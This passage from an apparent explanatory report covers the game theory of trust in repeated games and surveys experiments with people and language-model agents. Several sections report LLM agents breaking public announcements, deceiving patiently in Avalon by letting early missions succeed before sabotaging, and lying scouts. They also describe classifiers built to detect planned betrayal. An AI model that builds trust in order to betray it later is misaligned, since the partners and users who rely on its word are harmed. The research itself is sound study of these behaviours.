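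Suppose B follows the grim trigger rule, joining until A holds back and then holding back for good. If A holds back, it gets 14 instead of 10 in that round, a gain of 4. From then on both agents hold back and get 6 each, so A loses 4 in every further round. The expected number of further rounds is δ/(1 − δ), which is 1 when δ is 0.5 and 4 when δ is 0.8. When δ is at least 0.5, A gains nothing on average by holding back, so joining in every round is an equilibrium if both agents follow grim trigger. This holds even though nothing binds them and neither can check what the other intends. They only need to see what the other did in earlier rounds.

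### Why repetition brings the selection problem back

According to the folk theorem, a wide range of outcomes can be equilibria of a repeated game if the continuation probability is high enough. An outcome qualifies if it gives each agent more per round, on average, than the agent could guarantee itself whatever the others did. In version 3, the most an agent can guarantee itself is 6, by always holding back.

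Both agents joining in every round can be an equilibrium, with 10 each per round. So can a repeated three-round cycle in which both join twice and then only B joins. That cycle gives A an average of about 11.3 per round and B about 6.7. B will accept it if A would otherwise hold back for good and δ is close enough to 1. Both agents always holding back is also an equilibrium, whatever δ is.

Repetition therefore adds better outcomes to version 3 without removing the bad one, which creates a selection problem that a single round doesn't have. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber point out in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* that the folk theorem shows cooperation is possible but doesn't predict it.

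### How sure must an agent be before it starts?

The choice is easier to analyse if each agent picks one rule for the whole relationship, either grim trigger or always holding back. The table shows the agents' expected total payoffs when δ is 0.8 and the relationship lasts five rounds on average.

| Version 3 repeated, δ = 0.8 | B follows grim trigger | B always holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A follows grim trigger | 50, 50 | 24, 38 |
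| A always holds back | 38, 24 | 30, 30 |

This is a stag hunt. If B always holds back, A loses 6 at any δ by trying grim trigger, because it joins alone once and then stops. If B follows grim trigger, A gains 12 by following it too (50 instead of 38), and this gain grows with δ. The threshold belief is therefore 6/(12 + 6), or one third. For any δ of at least 0.5, the threshold is 3(1 − δ)/(1 + δ).

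| δ | Average number of rounds | Gain if B follows grim trigger | Threshold belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 0.714 | 3.5 | 6 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 12 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 32 | 0.16 |

When δ is 0.6, A could gain 2 or lose 6 by cooperating, as in version 2. Grim trigger becomes risk-dominant against always holding back when δ exceeds 5/7 (about 0.714). Between 0.5 and 0.714, cooperation is an equilibrium, but an agent that thinks its partner is equally likely to follow either rule should hold back.

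A doesn't need to know exactly how B would retaliate. Tit-for-tat, which joins first and then copies the partner's last action, produces the same table, because it also loses only one round to a partner that always holds back. But the calculation leaves out less obvious partners, such as one that joins for a while and then cheats.

### Which condition predicts what people do?

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018) pools experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Its main dataset covers 2,415 people and 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probability. Each person played several matches, usually with a new partner each time, and a match could last many rounds. The table shows how often people cooperated in the first round of a match.

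| Match | Cooperation not an equilibrium | Cooperation an equilibrium | Cooperation not risk-dominant | Cooperation risk-dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 34% | 51% | 36% | 54% |
| Seventh | 14% | 49% | 16% | 56% |
| Fifteenth | 17% | 53% | 20% | 63% |

Risk dominance predicts cooperation only slightly better than equilibrium alone does on these averages. The difference is clearer in games where cooperation is an equilibrium but not risk-dominant. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that people cooperated about as rarely in those games as in a prisoner's dilemma they played only once.

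Even risk dominance doesn't guarantee cooperation. Cooperation was risk-dominant in two games with a δ of 0.875, but by the seventh match, 86% of people cooperated in the game with a threshold belief of about 0.05, and only about a third did in the game with a threshold of about 0.35. High cooperation appeared only when the threshold was well below one half, so a δ of 0.8 might not be enough to get most people to join in version 3.

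People also had to learn how much repetition mattered. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 increased cooperation from 49% to 62% in the first match and from 20% to 81% by the fifteenth. People were 12 percentage points more likely to start by cooperating if their previous partner had done so, even though they were usually facing someone else. They may have been learning what to expect from the group. If a group's beliefs start near the threshold, a few early partners could move it toward either cooperation or defection.

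Participants in these experiments seem to have trusted each other mostly because they expected cooperation to bring higher future payoffs. When cooperation was an equilibrium, neither altruism nor risk aversion reliably predicted who would cooperate. Three rules (always defecting, grim trigger and tit-for-tat) accounted for most of the strategies in 15 of the 17 sets of results that Dal Bó and Fréchette compared.

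### When everyone knows the last round

Suppose both agents know that they will play version 3 exactly 30 times. In the last round, there are no later rounds to affect, so both hold back. Nothing they do in round 29 can change that, so they hold back then too, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. Yet people often cooperate for much of a game like this.

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed how a small doubt about the partner can stop the unravelling. Suppose B thinks there is a 5% chance that A is committed to tit-for-tat whatever the payoffs, perhaps because its owner built it that way. Suppose at first that B also expects an uncommitted A to hold back in every round.

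B could join until the last round, stopping early if A ever holds back. Compared with never joining, B gains 4 × 29 = 116 if A is committed and loses 6 if A is not. With a 5% chance that A is committed, the expected gain is 5% of 116, or 5.8, and the expected loss is 95% of 6, or 5.7, so joining is barely worthwhile. With a 10% chance, 15 rounds would be enough.

An uncommitted A has a reason to act as if it were committed. If it holds back in the first round, it reveals that it is uncommitted, and both agents then hold back until the end. If it copies tit-for-tat, B keeps joining and A keeps earning 10. Even if B knows that A is probably pretending, B can still do well to join, because A has good reason to keep pretending while many rounds remain. Cooperation breaks down only near the end, when a good record brings little further benefit. In the model of Kreps and colleagues, the number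 of rounds in which either agent holds back has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the length of the game.

Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, later tested the model with people and found that it predicted their behaviour well. Doubt about the length of the game can have a similar effect. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible in equilibrium.

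### Why mistakes make forgiveness valuable

Grim trigger works badly when agents make mistakes. Suppose each agent's action has a 1 in 8 chance of being reversed in each round. The chance that neither agent slips in a given round is (7/8)², or about 77%, so the first mistake comes after about four rounds on average. Two agents following grim trigger then punish each other for the rest of the relationship, although neither meant to defect.

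Tit-for-tat recovers more easily, but not reliably. Each agent copies the other's last action, so after a single slip they take turns holding back. They average 7 per round instead of 10 until another slip changes the pattern.

An agent using a more lenient rule, tit-for-two-tats, holds back only after its partner has done so twice in a row, so a single mistake spoils only one round. But a partner can exploit this rule by holding back every other round. The exploiter averages 12, while the lenient agent averages 5, less than it would get by never joining. How much an agent should forgive therefore depends on how common mistakes and exploiters are.

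Misleading observations create the same problem. A coding agent that finds a partner's edit missing may not know whether the partner broke its promise or the merge went wrong.

Fudenberg and colleagues tested how people cope with mistakes by having 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a δ of 7/8. In most sessions, a computer reversed each choice with probability 1/8, and players saw their partner's actual action but not the intended one. The table covers games in which cooperation was an equilibrium.

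| Behaviour | With reversals | Without reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated straight after the partner's first defection | 63–77% | 13–42% |
| Cooperated again straight after cooperation had broken down | 18–33% | 6–28% |
| Used a rule that looks back more than one round | 65% | 28% |

The last column includes earlier experiments with different payoffs, so the comparison isn't clean. Still, the difference after a first defection is large, and the successful strategies in the games with reversals were lenient. According to FORRT's replication record for *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, a 2016 replication succeeded.

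Forgiveness cannot fully protect cooperation from frequent errors. With the same payoffs throughout, people cooperated 78% of the time when the computer reversed no choices, 82% when it reversed 1 in 16, and 59% when it reversed 1 in 8.

### Language models with the same partner and with new ones

One of the first experiments on repeated play with language models seemed to show that they don't forgive a defection. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4, now long superseded, played ten rounds against a program that defected once and then always cooperated. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection. When the prompt explained what the program would do, GPT-4 defected in every round.

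This is weak evidence about forgiveness, because the program would cooperate whatever GPT-4 did, and defecting against it earned 10 points per round instead of 8. When told in the prompt that the other player sometimes made mistakes, GPT-4 started cooperating again in the third round, although defecting would still have earned more points. In the published 2025 version, Akata and colleagues also paired GPT-4 with people and found more joint cooperation when the model had to predict its partner's move before choosing its own.

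Other early results were more favourable. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) reports that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people did. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, ran a tournament between language models and 240 fixed strategies. The models tended to cooperate at first, retaliate when provoked and forgive. They scored about as well as the best-known strategies, or better.

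*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models and varied whether partners stayed together. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning), GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B in four dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. In the repeated games δ was 0.8, and agents could see the last three rounds. The scores below run from 0%, where everyone defects, to 100%, where everyone cooperates fully.

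| Setting | Average score |
|---|---|
| A single round | 7% |
| Same partners throughout | 59% |
| New partners each round, with their recent records | 32% |
| New partners each round, with their records and those of their past partners | 23% |

Both cooperation and constant defection can be equilibria in all three repeated settings. The models were much better at reaching cooperation with a partner they would meet again. With changing partners, an agent has to judge whether a defection on another agent's record was cheating or a fair response to cheating. Scores were lower when the models had the extra records, even though these should have helped them judge this. Uncertainty about others' intentions or strategies appeared in 58% of the models' explanations in these games.

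Agents also seem to have gained little from a record of cooperation. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record yet. But partners lacked a record only in the first round, so this could partly reflect a general decline in cooperation as play went on.

Changing δ to 0.7 or 0.9 in the prisoner's dilemma made little difference when partners stayed together. With the payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues used, cooperation is an equilibrium from a δ of 0.5 and risk-dominant from about 0.67. The original δ and both alternatives are above these thresholds, so the result doesn't prove that the models ignored the future. A value such as 0.4 would have been a better test. But when partners changed, a lower δ went with more cooperation, the opposite of what the incentives would suggest.

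Weaker models caused part of the shortfall, and competition between models could remove that part. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which users gradually switched to whichever models earned more. The average score rose to 99% when partners stayed together and fell to 2% in single-round games.

### Sensitivity to the size of the numbers

Multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves both continuation thresholds and the threshold belief unchanged. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) used this in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* to test whether models respond to incentives or to the size of the numbers. They ran 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, each between two copies of the same model, with multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000. The models knew the number of rounds in advance.

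Grok 4.20 cooperated between 27% and 91% of the time, depending on the multiplier, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ranged only from 37% to 45%. GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 235B also changed their behaviour, and the models did not all move in the same direction.

At every scale, Qwen and Grok cooperated more when the prompt described them as selfish than when it described them as cooperative. The reason is unclear. The prompt gave the payoffs as penalties to minimise and labelled the choices only "Option A" and "Option B", so the models may have misread which choice was the cooperative one.

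Han and colleagues also found that a model's next choice generally depended more on its own previous choice than on its partner's. This makes trust harder to build, because cooperating or retaliating has little effect on a partner that mostly repeats its own previous choice.

### What trust games measure

In a trust game, one player (the trustor) decides how much of a sum of money to send to another (the trustee). The amount usually triples on the way, and the trustee decides how much to return. The trustor breaks even if the trustee returns one third of what it receives. People return 37.2% on average, so a trustor gets back about $1.12 for each dollar sent. A trustor who expects a slightly lower return might therefore send nothing.

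Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, measured how much 20 models expect trustees to return. They showed a model five past transactions and asked what share the next trustee would return. They then used its answer to generate five new transactions and repeated the process 30 times. The original examples gradually lose their influence, leaving the model's own starting expectation. GPT-4.1's expectations were closest to how people behave, while GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast expected lower returns. The prompt described an economics experiment without saying that the trustee was an AI, so the results don't show what the models expect from each other.

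Trust can also depend on the stakes. In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) tried to build trust between two copies of an older model (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 or DeepSeek-V3). They used friendly conversation, prewritten dialogues or instructions describing an existing relationship, then measured trust with an investment game, a questionnaire and attempts at persuasion. The models invested readily mainly when the stakes were low. Without any attempt to build trust, one model's average investment score fell from 58% at low stakes to 33% at high stakes, while another's stayed at 75%.

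Trust that comes from a friendly conversation rests on cheap talk, so it differs from the trust that repeated play can build. The trust that the models reported in the questionnaire had either little relation or a strongly negative one to how much they invested and how easily their partner persuaded them.

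## Can repeated play expose a deceiver?

Kept promises are good evidence that a partner is honest only if a dishonest partner would probably have broken some of them. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be an honest agent, which keeps every promise, or an opportunist, which has a 20% chance of breaking each one. The opportunist keeps ten promises in a row with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. After ten kept promises, A's confidence that B is honest should therefore be 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.11), or about 0.90.

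Now suppose the opportunist keeps its word until a large prize is at stake. It always keeps small promises, just as an honest agent does, so A's confidence stays at 0.50 whether A has seen it keep ten of them or a hundred.

A usually won't know which kind of opportunist it might be facing. If it gives each kind a probability of 0.25, ten kept promises raise its confidence in B's honesty to only 0.64. The chance that B would keep a promise to join when a large prize is at stake is then about 0.67. That is enough for A to join if it has the payoffs of version 1, where the threshold belief is 0.6, but not if it has those of version 2, where the threshold is 0.75.

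### False friends

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a receiver that must decide whether to trust a sender whose motives are uncertain. The sender has information the receiver needs, and is either a friend, who wants the receiver to do well, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. An enemy that always lied would soon have no influence, so it gives accurate and useful information for a while, then lies when the stakes are high enough to justify losing its credibility.

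The receiver benefits from the enemy's early honesty, so whether it ends up worse off depends on how much the final lie harms it. Enemies can't all wait for the large prize before lying. If they did, receivers would trust every early message and become suspicious when the prize arrived, so an enemy would do better to lie earlier. In equilibrium some enemies lie early, so a clean record is some evidence of friendship, though weak.

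Ettinger and Jehiel (2021), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, tested with people whether repeated play can expose a deceiver. Each sender played 20 rounds with the same receiver, and in the main version the fifth round counted five times as much as any other. One in five senders was a program that always told the truth. The rest were people who earned more by misleading the receiver. After each round, the receiver learned whether the message had been true.

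About 28% of the human senders told the truth for four rounds and lied in the fifth, compared with the roughly 14% expected if everyone reasoned perfectly. These senders earned more than those who used other strategies. Most receivers who had not yet seen a lie were not especially cautious in the fifth round.

Ettinger and Jehiel can explain the results by assuming that three quarters of the participants reasoned coarsely. Receivers knew that human senders lied about half the time overall, and a coarse reasoner assumes that this rate applies in every round. After four true messages, such a receiver puts the chance of facing a human at 20% and the chance of a lie in the fifth round at 10%. But because so many human senders waited until that round to lie, the real chance of a lie could have been slightly above one half.

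### Starting small

A can also raise the stakes gradually, so that an early betrayal does it little harm. The economist Joel Watson developed this idea in models where two partners choose the stakes of their relationship as well as whether to cooperate. Firms do something similar when they give a new supplier a trial order before a large project. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) studies this practice.

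Whether the test works depends on how much the opportunist values the future. Suppose all payoffs in version 3, the prisoner's dilemma, are multiplied by the current stakes, which are 1 in this round and g in the next. Let w be the weight the opportunist gives to next round's payoffs. This weight may be lower than A's, for instance because the opportunist's owner plans to shut it down soon.

If the opportunist betrays A now, it gets 14 in this round and 6g in the next, when both agents hold back. If it waits one round, it gets 10 now and 14g in the next. Betraying now is better when 14 + 6wg > 10 + 14wg, or equivalently when g < 1/(2w).

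| Weight on the next round | Betrays now if the next round's stakes are below |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.50 times the current stakes |
| 0.3 | 1.67 times |
| 0.4 | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 1.00 times |
| 0.9 | 0.56 times |

An opportunist with a weight of 0.3 therefore betrays at once if the stakes grow by no more than about 67% a round. One with a weight of 0.9 passes the test at any rate of growth. It betrays only when the stakes are about to fall by more than 44%, such as when a single large prize is on offer or the relationship is about to end.

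Starting small also lets a pessimistic agent risk cooperating. With full stakes from the start and a continuation probability of 0.8, A had to believe there was at least a one-third chance that its partner would follow grim trigger instead of always holding back. That threshold falls to about 0.06 if the stakes start at a tenth of their full size and grow by 60% a round until they reach it, and to about 0.02 if they start at a hundredth. This is consistent with Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment*, which shows that good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they are about each other at first.

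Starting at lower stakes for safety reduces honest agents' expected payoffs. Two agents that always cooperate would expect 50 each at full stakes, but only about 25 if they start at a tenth of those stakes and 9 if they start at a hundredth.

The partners must also keep to their schedule. If A would double the stakes after the first kept promise, the opportunist with a weight of 0.3 does better to wait. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) studies partners who can revise their plans. Good and bad partners separate quickly in the most efficient equilibria of *Starting Small and Commitment*, but the outcome differs when plans must survive renegotiation.

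### Four patterns over ten rounds

*When Agents Lie*, the experiment with private plans and public announcements in six games, also shows how language models behave when they can see whether others keep their word. After each of the ten rounds, Shi and colleagues showed every agent the group's announcements, actions and payoffs, and asked it to rate the others' trustworthiness from 1 to 5. The agent's next planning prompt included these ratings.

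Shi and colleagues found four patterns in how often agents broke their announcements. The table gives examples from groups made up entirely of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama 4 Maverick.

| Pattern | Model and game | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays high | GPT-5.2, diner's dilemma | 90% | 97% | 100% | 92% |
| Falls quickly | Claude, diner's dilemma | 100% | 6% | 22% | 21% |
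| Falls quickly | GPT-5.2, public goods | 97% | 62% | 11% | 5% |
| Falls gradually | Claude, shared lake | 95% | 76% | 48% | 41% |
| Falls gradually | Llama, weakest link | 72% | 52% | 12% | 10% |
| Rises | GPT-5.2, volunteer's dilemma | 10% | 19% | 36% | 33% |

Agents often became more honest without cooperating more. In the diner's dilemma, the agents mostly stopped promising to order the cheap dish, but Claude's average payoff stayed at about 2.00 in every round, which is what agents earn when everyone orders the expensive one. In the public goods game, GPT-5.2's payoffs ended at 5.03, barely above the 5.00 that agents earn when nobody contributes. But Claude's average payoff in that game rose from 5.00 to 6.07, which implies contributions of about two tokens out of five, and its average trust rating rose from 1.0 to 4.2.

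The ratings mostly tracked whether announcements were accurate. The Llama agents that announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one gave each other an average trust rating of 1.07, although they had cooperated throughout.

An agent's record in one game is also weak evidence of how it will play another. Claude, for example, behaved in opposite ways in the weakest-link game and the first round of the diner's dilemma.

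### Payoff gaps that did not close

In mixed groups, one or two agents used a different model from the rest. The table shows average payoffs in the diner's dilemma when the single agent announced first.

| Group | Single agent | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| One Llama, four GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| One Llama, four Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| One GPT-5.2, four Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 |
| One Claude, four Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 |
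| One Claude, four GPT-5.2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. Letting the lone Llama agent announce last, after hearing everyone else, increased its losses.

Shi and colleagues think Llama treated announcements as commitments while GPT-5.2 and Claude treated them as cheap talk. The payoffs suggest that this is only part of the explanation. If the other four agents always order the expensive dish, Llama earns −1.80 by ordering the cheap one and 2.00 by ordering the expensive one. Its average of 0.02 among Claude agents would then mean that it ordered the cheap dish about 52% of the time, compared with about 31% among GPT-5.2 agents. Yet Llama did worst among the Claude agents, which usually announced truthfully that they would not cooperate. They made false announcements only about 14% of the time, compared with 79% for GPT-5.2.

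The largest gaps were in a game about a bar that is worth visiting only if fewer than half of the group go. One Claude agent among four Llama agents earned an average of 7.40 when it announced first, while the others earned about 0.04. Llama agents playing only with each other also earned almost nothing, so this was not exploitation in the same sense. The Llama agents nearly always stayed at home, which left the prize for anyone who went.

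### Why a written plan is not proof of intent

A private plan to break an announcement may not be direct evidence of deception. Shi and colleagues caution that the plan is itself text generated by the model and may not reflect the process behind its choice. Each agent also saw its own plan again just before it acted, so some agents may have broken their promises partly because they were following what they had already written.

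A written plan can also fail to reveal a lie. Tirapongprasert and colleagues examined the private reasoning of Gemma 3 12B agents instructed to deceive. A classifier trained on the words and word pairs in that reasoning couldn't tell promises the agents meant to break from those they meant to keep. Another classifier, trained on the model's internal activity as it stated its action, separated them perfectly, but it may have detected only that the model was about to write "Defect". The data also included only 25 promises that the agents meant to keep, out of 1,261.

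### When the name stays and the role changes

*Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) studied reputation in 188 games of Avalon played by GPT-5.1 agents. In the five-player version, three good players try to complete missions and two evil players secretly try to sabotage them. The players discuss and vote on who goes on each mission. After each game, the agents learned everyone's role and, in most of the experiments, wrote observations about the others that they carried into later games. They kept their names but drew new roles at random for each game.

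In one series of 50 games, the two players with the most favourable descriptions after game 20 joined 46% more mission teams over the next 30 games than the two with the fewest. This use of reputation was questionable because a player's earlier roles had no bearing on its current one, yet descriptions depended heavily on those earlier roles. For example, other agents called one player, Bob, "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he was good and never after games in which he was evil. A player's reputation could therefore depend partly on which roles it had been assigned. Some agents noticed the problem, and in game 35 Bob warned that relying on past games could be a trap.

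Memory may still have helped by showing how each player behaved in different roles. In groups of five to ten, evil players won 40 of 60 games with memory and 48 of 60 without it. That difference could easily be due to chance.

Evil players that reasoned more also tended to deceive more patiently. In 9 of 12 five-player games at medium or high reasoning effort, they let early missions succeed before sabotaging later ones. They did so in none of the six matched games at low effort and in 27 of 76 other low-effort games. The samples are small, and the prompt told evil players to deceive while appearing trustworthy. But Sobel's theory predicts this tactic, which makes early cooperation less informative about more capable opponents.

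### Reputation among potential attackers

Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, tested reputation in a game where twenty GPT-5-mini agents built up industry and armed forces and could attack their neighbours. All the agents lost if they exhausted a shared stock of natural resources. They announced whether they would attack on the next turn and, if so, whom. In some runs, each agent also saw how often its neighbours' past announcements had matched their actions.

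Without explicit permission to lie, 44% of announcements were false, compared with 65% with permission. Reputation left the overall rate of false announcements almost unchanged. It did reduce attacks by agents that had just promised peace, but these were already rare, at 0.4% to 2% of announcements depending on the condition.

Most of the false announcements were threats of an attack that never came or that hit a different neighbour from the one named. Some may have been changes of plan, because the situation could change before the next turn. An abandoned threat and a broken promise of peace also counted the same in the reputation score, even though the broken promise does far more harm to a neighbour that relied on it.

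Groups with reputation information survived more often, with extinctions falling from 13% of runs to zero. When agents were not given permission to lie, the share of the natural stock remaining also rose from 40% to 54%. The number of attacks hardly changed. Reputation information did not make announcements more truthful in general, and the study doesn't establish how it helped.

### Finding the lying scout

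Agents can expose a liar more directly when they have several sources to compare. In August 2026, Anthropic tested this with a listener that made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision. The scouts' reports partly overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. Nobody warned the listener that a scout might be unreliable.

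When two scouts contradict each other, the listener knows only that at least one is wrong. If a third agrees with one of them, the listener has reason to suspect the other. Anthropic compared the models with a rule that trusted every report and another that ignored the liar once two other scouts had contradicted it. As the liar became less truthful, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy on route decisions stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' fell to 62%. Newer models generally came closer to the better rule.

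A scout that lies at a fixed rate is easy to detect. If it lies 30% of the time, it has less than a 3% chance of telling the truth in ten decisions in a row. But if a scout waited until the most important decision to lie, there would be no earlier lies to detect.

In Anthropic's "hidden profile" test, agents do badly if they make the opposite mistake and put too little trust in a lone truthful source. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, but individual agents also held facts that favoured the right one. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

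A rule that dismisses any source contradicted by two others would help with the scouts but hurt here, because three agents who agree because they have all read the same facts provide only one piece of evidence. However, the test doesn't show how much of the failure came from disbelief, since an agent may also have kept its decisive fact to itself or given in too easily.

### What can defeat a record

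A single broken promise proves that a partner is not honest only if honest agents never make mistakes. Suppose chance reverses 10% of all actions in the opening example. The honest agent then appears to break 10% of its promises and the random opportunist 26%. After ten promises, A's confidence that B is honest should be about 0.88 if B appears to have kept all of them, 0.69 if it appears to have broken one and 0.41 if it appears to have broken two. A patient opportunist could betray A once, call it an accident and keep much of its reputation. *Dynamic Deception* has a related theoretical result, in which noisier observation conceals an informed player's early actions for longer.

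Tirapongprasert and colleagues used the same 10% error rate in their repeated prisoner's dilemma. Messages helped agents with neutral instructions recover from mistakes. After both agents had defected, messages raised their chance of cooperating again from 9% to 22%. Deceptive agents used messages to promise cooperation but kept defecting. *The Way People Lie in Markets* (Tergiman and Villeval, 2020) reports experiments with people in which reputation reduced lies that investors could later detect but had no effect on lies that the speaker could deny.

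Short memory weakens the punishment for betrayal. In version 3, suppose A's partners refuse to join only while a betrayal remains in the record they can see. A gains 4 at once by betraying, then loses 4 in each round of punishment, weighted by the chance of reaching that round. With a continuation probability of 0.8, one round of memory gives an expected loss of 3.2, which is too little to deter A, but two rounds raise it to 5.76, which is enough. With a continuation probability of 0.6, deterring A takes three rounds of memory.

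An agent can escape its record by taking a new identity. In version 3, an agent that meets a trusting partner under a new name each round earns 14 per round, compared with 10 for staying honest. Anthropic notes that AI agents enter markets with "no reputation to lose" and that their operators can copy or repurpose them at will.

Starting every newcomer at low stakes reduces this advantage. If stakes begin at a tenth of full size and grow by 60% a round, an agent that cooperates until they reach full size, then betrays its partner and starts again, averages about 5 per round. An honest agent earns 10 per round once it reaches full stakes, but honest newcomers must also go through the slow start.

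An agent's owner can replace its model or instructions without changing its name. If there is a 30% chance that B's owner has done this since B kept those first ten promises, and A knows nothing about how the replacement would behave, A's confidence in B should fall from 0.90 to about 0.78. The new agent can behave very differently from the old one, for instance if the owner of an agent in the weakest-link game replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with Llama 4 Maverick.

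An agent may find it hard to act on a suspicion, even a correct one, or to check it. In a two-player game an agent can stop cooperating with a cheat, but in the shared-apple game of Tirapongprasert and colleagues, agents that stopped cleaning would also have hurt the honest members of the group. *The Confidence Game* (2026) points out that most models of reputation assume the receiver learns about the sender whatever either of them does. But an agent that stops dealing with a suspect may get no more evidence, and so may never find out that its suspicion was wrong.

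## What if agents prefer different equilibria or hold different beliefs?

Two agents can be honest, trust each other and still fail to coordinate, because each expects the other to give way. In the battle of the sexes game, two assistants must reserve the same meeting slot, but their owners prefer different slots. The version below uses the payoffs from Affonso's test of 25 models.

| Battle of the sexes | B holds 11:00 | B holds 13:00 |
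|---|---|---|
| A holds 11:00 | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| A holds 13:00 | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

Payoff dominance doesn't select a slot because the agents disagree about which match is better. Risk dominance doesn't either, because the product of what the two agents would lose by leaving is 70 at each match. Messages are easy to believe here, since an agent that says "11:00" gains nothing by going elsewhere. But if A says "11:00" and B says "13:00", the agents still don't know which slot to choose, even though both messages are sincere.

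In the third equilibrium, the agents randomise. A holds 11:00 with probability 10/17 (about 0.59) and B does so with probability 7/17 (about 0.41). A then earns an average of 10 × 7/17 by holding 11:00 and 7 × 10/17 by holding 13:00. Both equal about 4.1, so A has no reason to change its odds, and neither does B. They match only 48% of the time, and each earns less than the 7 it would get if both always held the time it likes less.

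### Sharing a coin

Now suppose both agents see the same coin toss, and both know that heads means 11:00 and tails means 13:00. They always choose the same time and earn 8.5 each on average. This needs no enforcement, because when the coin lands tails, A expects B to choose 13:00, so A gets 7 by doing the same and nothing by insisting on 11:00.

Robert Aumann introduced the general idea, correlated equilibrium, in 1974. A random device picks a combination of actions and shows each agent its own action. This is a correlated equilibrium if no agent can gain by deviating from its assigned action, given what that action implies about the others' actions. In a Nash equilibrium, agents that randomise do so independently, which is why the agents above so often fail to coordinate.

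The device can be any event that both agents observe, such as whether a public timestamp ends in an even digit. The agents still have to use the same event and read it the same way. If they use a coin and B reverses A's reading, taking heads to mean 13:00, the two never meet. A focal point might solve this pure matching problem.

Even without a coin, some models do better than they would by randomising independently. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in single rounds of several games, where each model played with a copy of itself and was told so. A score of 0 meant doing as well as the worst symmetric equilibrium, 1 meant the best joint outcome and −1 meant the worst joint outcome. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in the battle of the sexes, which would mean matching 73% to 79% of the time in the two-slot game above. The much smaller Gemma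 4 e4B scored −0.88, which would mean matching about 6% of the time, close to the 0% that results when both copies always choose their own favourite.

### Taking turns

If the agents meet repeatedly, they can use the round number instead of the coin. They choose 11:00 in odd rounds and 13:00 in even ones, and again average 8.5 each. *The Coordination Gap* (2026), which develops measures of alternation, notes that taking turns combines full efficiency with equal access.

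Each turn is an equilibrium of the single round, so an agent that expects its partner to keep to the pattern should keep to it too. But one agent may try to change the pattern. Suppose B would give way for good after a single mismatch. If A insists on 11:00 in one of B's rounds, it loses 7 in that round, then gains 3 in every later round that would have been B's. A comes out ahead if the continuation probability is above about 0.84. In a long relationship, an agent therefore has reason to insist on its preferred time if its partner yields easily, which gives the partner a reason not to yield.

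Early language models were poor at taking turns. In the 2023 experiments by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 could predict that its partner was alternating but kept choosing its own preferred option. When the prompt asked it to predict the partner's move before choosing, it began to alternate in round 6. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this prompt also made human partners more likely to think they were playing a person.

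In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents coordinated almost perfectly by the end of a repeated battle of the sexes, GPT-4o agents coordinated moderately, and Llama 3.1 405B agents remained largely uncoordinated. These models are now old. A high matching rate also doesn't show that agents took turns, because one of them may have given way every time. Affonso's newer test included a scripted partner that alternated, but the paper doesn't report results for those games separately.

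Alternating between cooperating and holding out doesn't help if both agents make the same move each round. In snowdrift, a pair that takes turns holding out averages 3 points each, as much as a pair that always cooperates. A pair that cooperates together in one round and holds out together in the next averages only 1.5 each. In the experiment by Lorè and colleagues, among pairs in which both agents alternated perfectly, 88% of the Qwen pairs and 80% of the Granite pairs made the same move each round.

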